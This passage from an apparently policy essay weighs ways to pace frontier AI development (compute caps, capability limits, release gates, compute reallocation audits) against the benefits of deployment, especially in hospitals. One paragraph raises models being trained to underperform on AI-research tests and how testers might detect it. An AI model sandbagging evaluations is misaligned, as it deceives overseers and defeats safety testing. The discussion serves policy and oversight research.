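so the same model should become about 1.5 times cheaper to run each year through better hardware alone. The table applies the three rates to a task for which a model reasons at length and writes 30,000 tokens, such as going through a complicated patient's whole record. That costs $1.20 at the current price of Fable 5.2's output.

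| What happens to the price | Yearly fall | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| It falls as fast as in recent years | 13-fold | 9 cents | 0.7 cents |
| It falls at the rate for older capabilities | 4.7-fold | 26 cents | 5 cents |
| Only computing gets cheaper | 1.5-fold | 80 cents | 53 cents |

At the middle rate, a clinic that can now afford a careful review for its sickest patients could run one for all its patients within two years. Staff would still have to read the results, and their time is already the larger expense. Nils Lehr, an economist commenting on the article, adds that AI companies lose money, so investors may be subsidising part of the fall in prices. If a pause frightened those investors away, prices might rise for a while.

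Making models cheaper to run helps AI companies and criminals as well as patients. If the price falls to a fifth, a company can afford five times as many copies of its best model for AI research, and criminals also pay a fifth as much.

### Five borderline cases

Three simple rules show how hard the line is to draw.

- A compute cap forbids any training run above 10²⁶ operations.
- A capability limit forbids anyone to make a model that is better than today's best at AI research, hacking or designing biological weapons.
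- A release gate forbids developers to give a new model to outsiders until it has passed a safety test.

| Case | Compute cap | Capability limit | Release gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital fine-tunes an existing model on its records | Allowed, unless the cap counts the original training | Allowed if the model stays within the limit | Does not apply if the hospital keeps the model to itself |
| A vendor adds tools and longer reasoning | Does not apply | Depends on whether testers include the tools | Applies only if the product counts as a new model |
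| A developer trains a small model on a large one's outputs | Allowed | Allowed if the small model stays within the limit | Test required, unless small models are exempt |
| A company trains a biology-only model at frontier scale | Forbidden | Depends on the biology test | Training allowed, with a test before release |
| A developer retrains a model to fix a safety fault | Allowed, unless the cap counts the original training | Allowed if the model stays within the limit | The repair waits for the test |

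Suppose a hospital group fine-tunes a trillion-parameter model on 10 million notes of 500 tokens each. That takes 3 × 10²² operations, or 0.03% of the cap. But the California and New York laws add the compute used in later fine-tuning to a model's original total. If a cap did the same, the hospital could not fine-tune any model already over the cap. The cap should count only new training, and it should add up a developer's repeated runs so that nobody can avoid it by splitting a large run into many small ones. Under a capability limit, the fine-tuned model would need retesting, which the model's original developer is far better equipped to do than the hospital.

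Adding tools and longer reasoning involves no training, so the cap on training compute does not cover it. Microsoft's MAI-DxO improved existing models this way, and patients might benefit greatly. The same vendor could give a model a web browser, a programming environment and permission to act for days, which matters much more for safety. A regulator could leave most additions alone and require a new test when a product lets a model run its own code or act on outside computers.

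Training a small model on a large one's outputs is called distillation. A hospital might want such a model because it could run on the hospital's own machines, so patients' records would never leave the building. Training an eight-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10²² operations, about one two-thousandth of the cap. Generating those tokens with the large model would take some 2 × 10²⁴ operations, about 40 times as many, but this counts as use, not training. An outsider who bought the tokens at Anthropic's current price would pay $40 million, and the company would record the whole amount as service to a customer. Developers could easily get round a cap that ignored this. But a ban on all distillation would remove one of the cheapest routes to private medical AI, so it makes more sense to require the large model's developer to approve each substantial project.

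The biology-only model is the only case that the compute cap forbids outright, although it may be the most useful to medicine. A capability limit would allow or block it depending on how strictly the testers judged its help with weapons. A perplexity limit would probably miss it, because OpenAI measures perplexity on its own software code, which a model trained only on biology would predict badly however good it was at designing viruses. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) makes the same point with a hypothetical model that is very capable but never learned to use the letter Z.

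A release gate can cause serious harm by delaying repairs, even though retraining to fix a fault should be the easiest case. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations and holds a million conversations a day. If the repaired version waits 30 days for its test, the faulty one gives dangerous advice 300 more times. Repairs therefore need a fast route through the gate, with the full test afterwards. A capability limit has a different problem, because the same training may make a model both safer and more useful. A developer could describe almost any upgrade as a repair, so someone would have to compare the old and new versions' abilities in AI research and hacking.

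Of the three rules, the capability limit gives the most sensible answers, but it relies on tests that companies would have a motive to fail. They might train a model to do badly on AI research tasks during testing. The AI Futures Project thinks testers could probably detect this by fine-tuning the model on such tasks and seeing whether its hidden ability returns.

### Policing the line

A limit on large training runs is much easier to enforce than a limit on use. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, and nobody could hide many of them. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a United Nations brief (2025), adds that inspectors can measure computing power and that only a few companies own enough of it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that a regulator can also verify a run's compute after it has ended.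 By contrast, more than a billion people use AI, and enforcing a rule about what they may ask for would require reading their requests.

The same data centre can run models for hospitals in the morning and train a new model at night, so inspectors would have to know what the chips are doing to stop development and spare deployment. The AI Futures Project's bluntest proposal is to make frontier companies spend all of their computing power on serving existing models to outside customers, which is close to slowing development only. The group regards this as a stopgap, and admits that companies might stockpile training data beforehand and that their engineers would keep making models cheaper to run. Taken literally, the proposal would also leave no computing power for fixing flaws in existing models.

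The group's longer-term version reserves at least 70% of computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the results of the safety research and most of its code. They would gain little by disguising capabilities work as safety research, since competitors could read it too.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how a company could prove such a split. It would log every job on its chips, classify each as capabilities work or not, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. In their hypothetical example, a company cuts capabilities work from 64% of its computing to 19% and raises customer service from 19% to 51%. They guess that capping capabilities work at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They concede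 that many jobs are hard to classify. Their definition of capabilities work covers anything that improves capability at all, which would include many safety repairs.

An auditor would need wide access. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. In hospitals, such access raises concerns about patients' privacy. Engineers are working on ways to prove what a chip is doing without revealing the data. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives the example of a proof that certain computers are "only being used for inference and not training". Such tools would matter most between countries that do not trust each other's auditors. Within one country, auditors and whistleblowers may be enough.

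In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Anton Leicht (2026) sorts the proposals into three types. Input limits reduce the resources used for development, such as chips. Safety gates make further development depend on meeting a standard. Speed limits allow only so much progress at a time. Leicht wants governments to prepare all three and use them in sequence.

Input limits interfere least with deployment, because the chips they free can serve customers. IFP, an American think tank, wants a conditional version that would shift computing power and talent towards wider use and new applications if automated AI research passed a danger threshold. Leicht notes that input limits are popular because they are easy to measure, but thinks they are also fairly easy to game. A safety gate can restrict training, internal use or release, depending on where the law puts it. A speed limit such as Amodei's waiting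 period would barely affect hospitals, but an inspector would have to tell AI research from ordinary programming. Millidge admits that his narrow pause would also be hard to police.

Governments could also treat development and deployment as separate problems. *How should you slow AI progress if it becomes necessary* (June 2026) proposes a hard cap on computing power for research to prevent sudden dangers, and a tax on the use of very capable models to slow job losses. The tax would apply to hospitals unless lawmakers exempted them.

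Leicht mainly worries that politicians will act in a hurry. If nobody has prepared a careful method before the next alarming incident, politicians may shut down a laboratory, ban the deployment of new models or order companies to use all their chips to serve customers. The US government's order against Fable 5 suggests that Leicht is right to worry.

### Open weights and foreign competitors

Inspectors can do very little about models that people have already downloaded. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip lagged the frontier by a year or less. Users can fine-tune these models, add tools and remove safeguards at home. Inspectors could not use a compute cap to detect these changes or a release gate to recall the models.

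A hospital benefits from being able to keep an open-weight model for as long as it likes, whatever happens to the developer, but nobody can force it to install a fix. For safety, it matters most whether developers keep releasing stronger open models. A worldwide pause on training would keep open models near today's level of capability, while a pause in one country would leave foreign developers free to release stronger ones.

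Amodei's main reason for rejecting a full pause is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies lead China's by four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese companies learn a great deal by distilling American models and using American research. After a halt, they would have nothing newer to copy. Selling existing models more widely would help them reach the level of those models, but not go beyond it.

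In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026), of the research organisation Forethought, is less worried, arguing that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. If American companies used only a fifth of theirs to make models more capable, they would still use 1.8 times China's entire supply. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips. This would make the American advantage smaller than nine to one suggests, because three American companies sharing that fifth equally would each have only 0.6 times what a single Chinese project could use.

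Whether the United States can slow down alone depends on how long the slowdown lasts. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, and the American lead is nowhere near that long. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate with China, and resume as slowly as the race allowed if the talks failed. A year of American restraint seems feasible on any of these estimates, and companies could use it to make their model weights harder to steal. A purely national policy looks untenable for anything much longer.

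### The jump when a pause ends

Karnofsky also objected to a partial pause, in which a government bans large training runs but lets companies keep buying chips and finding better methods, because progress might be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. The AI Futures Project calls the unused chips "dry tinder". Leicht, too, considers it a blunder to stop and then resume from a worse position.

A simple formula gives the possible size of the jump. If the computing power available for one training run grows *h*-fold a year during the pause, and better methods make each operation *a* times as useful, then after *T* years the first new run could be larger by a factor of

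jump = (h × a)^T

Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. Suppose the largest possible training run grew that fast during a pause, and methods improved threefold a year, a figure invented for illustration. Effective compute would then jump 12-fold at the end of a one-year pause and 144-fold at the end of a two-year pause. If investors lost interest and computing power grew only 1.5-fold a year, with methods improving at the same rate, the two-year jump would be about 20-fold.

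Supporters of a pause can reply that even the largest jump only brings AI to where it would have been anyway, and that safety researchers gain two years. That is true, but they would have spent those years studying weaker models. Without the pause, they would have seen several intermediate generations of models, each of which might have revealed a problem while it was still small.

A better reply is to lift the limit gradually. If a regulator let the largest permitted run double every three months, companies would take a year to use a 16-fold increase in computing power. Improved methods would still take effect all at once in the first new run, so the regulator would need to limit capability as well. Companies would also press for faster increases because their idle chips would lose value every month.

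Karnofsky thought a ban on large training runs would probably be good even without limits on hardware, if Congress passed it with broad public support, because it would show other countries that the danger was serious. He opposed a ban imposed by executive orders that the next president might cancel. This distinction is sensible because a pause that could end suddenly is the most likely to produce a jump.

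Wider use of existing models makes the jump larger. On the day the pause ends, a company could start training on every chip it bought during the pause to serve hospitals and other customers. For international agreements, the AI Futures Project has suggested a drastic remedy, "mutually assured compute destruction", to remove the temptation to put idle chips to work if the agreement collapsed. That would also destroy the chips that hospitals had come to rely on.

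The group also proposes refitting data centres so that they can only run models, not train them. If this worked, hospitals could have as many chips as they needed without adding to the jump. But much of reinforcement learning consists of letting a model attempt tasks, which uses a chip in the same way as answering a doctor's question. A company could produce the attempts in the refitted data centre and do the rest of the training elsewhere, so inspectors would still have to check where the outputs went.
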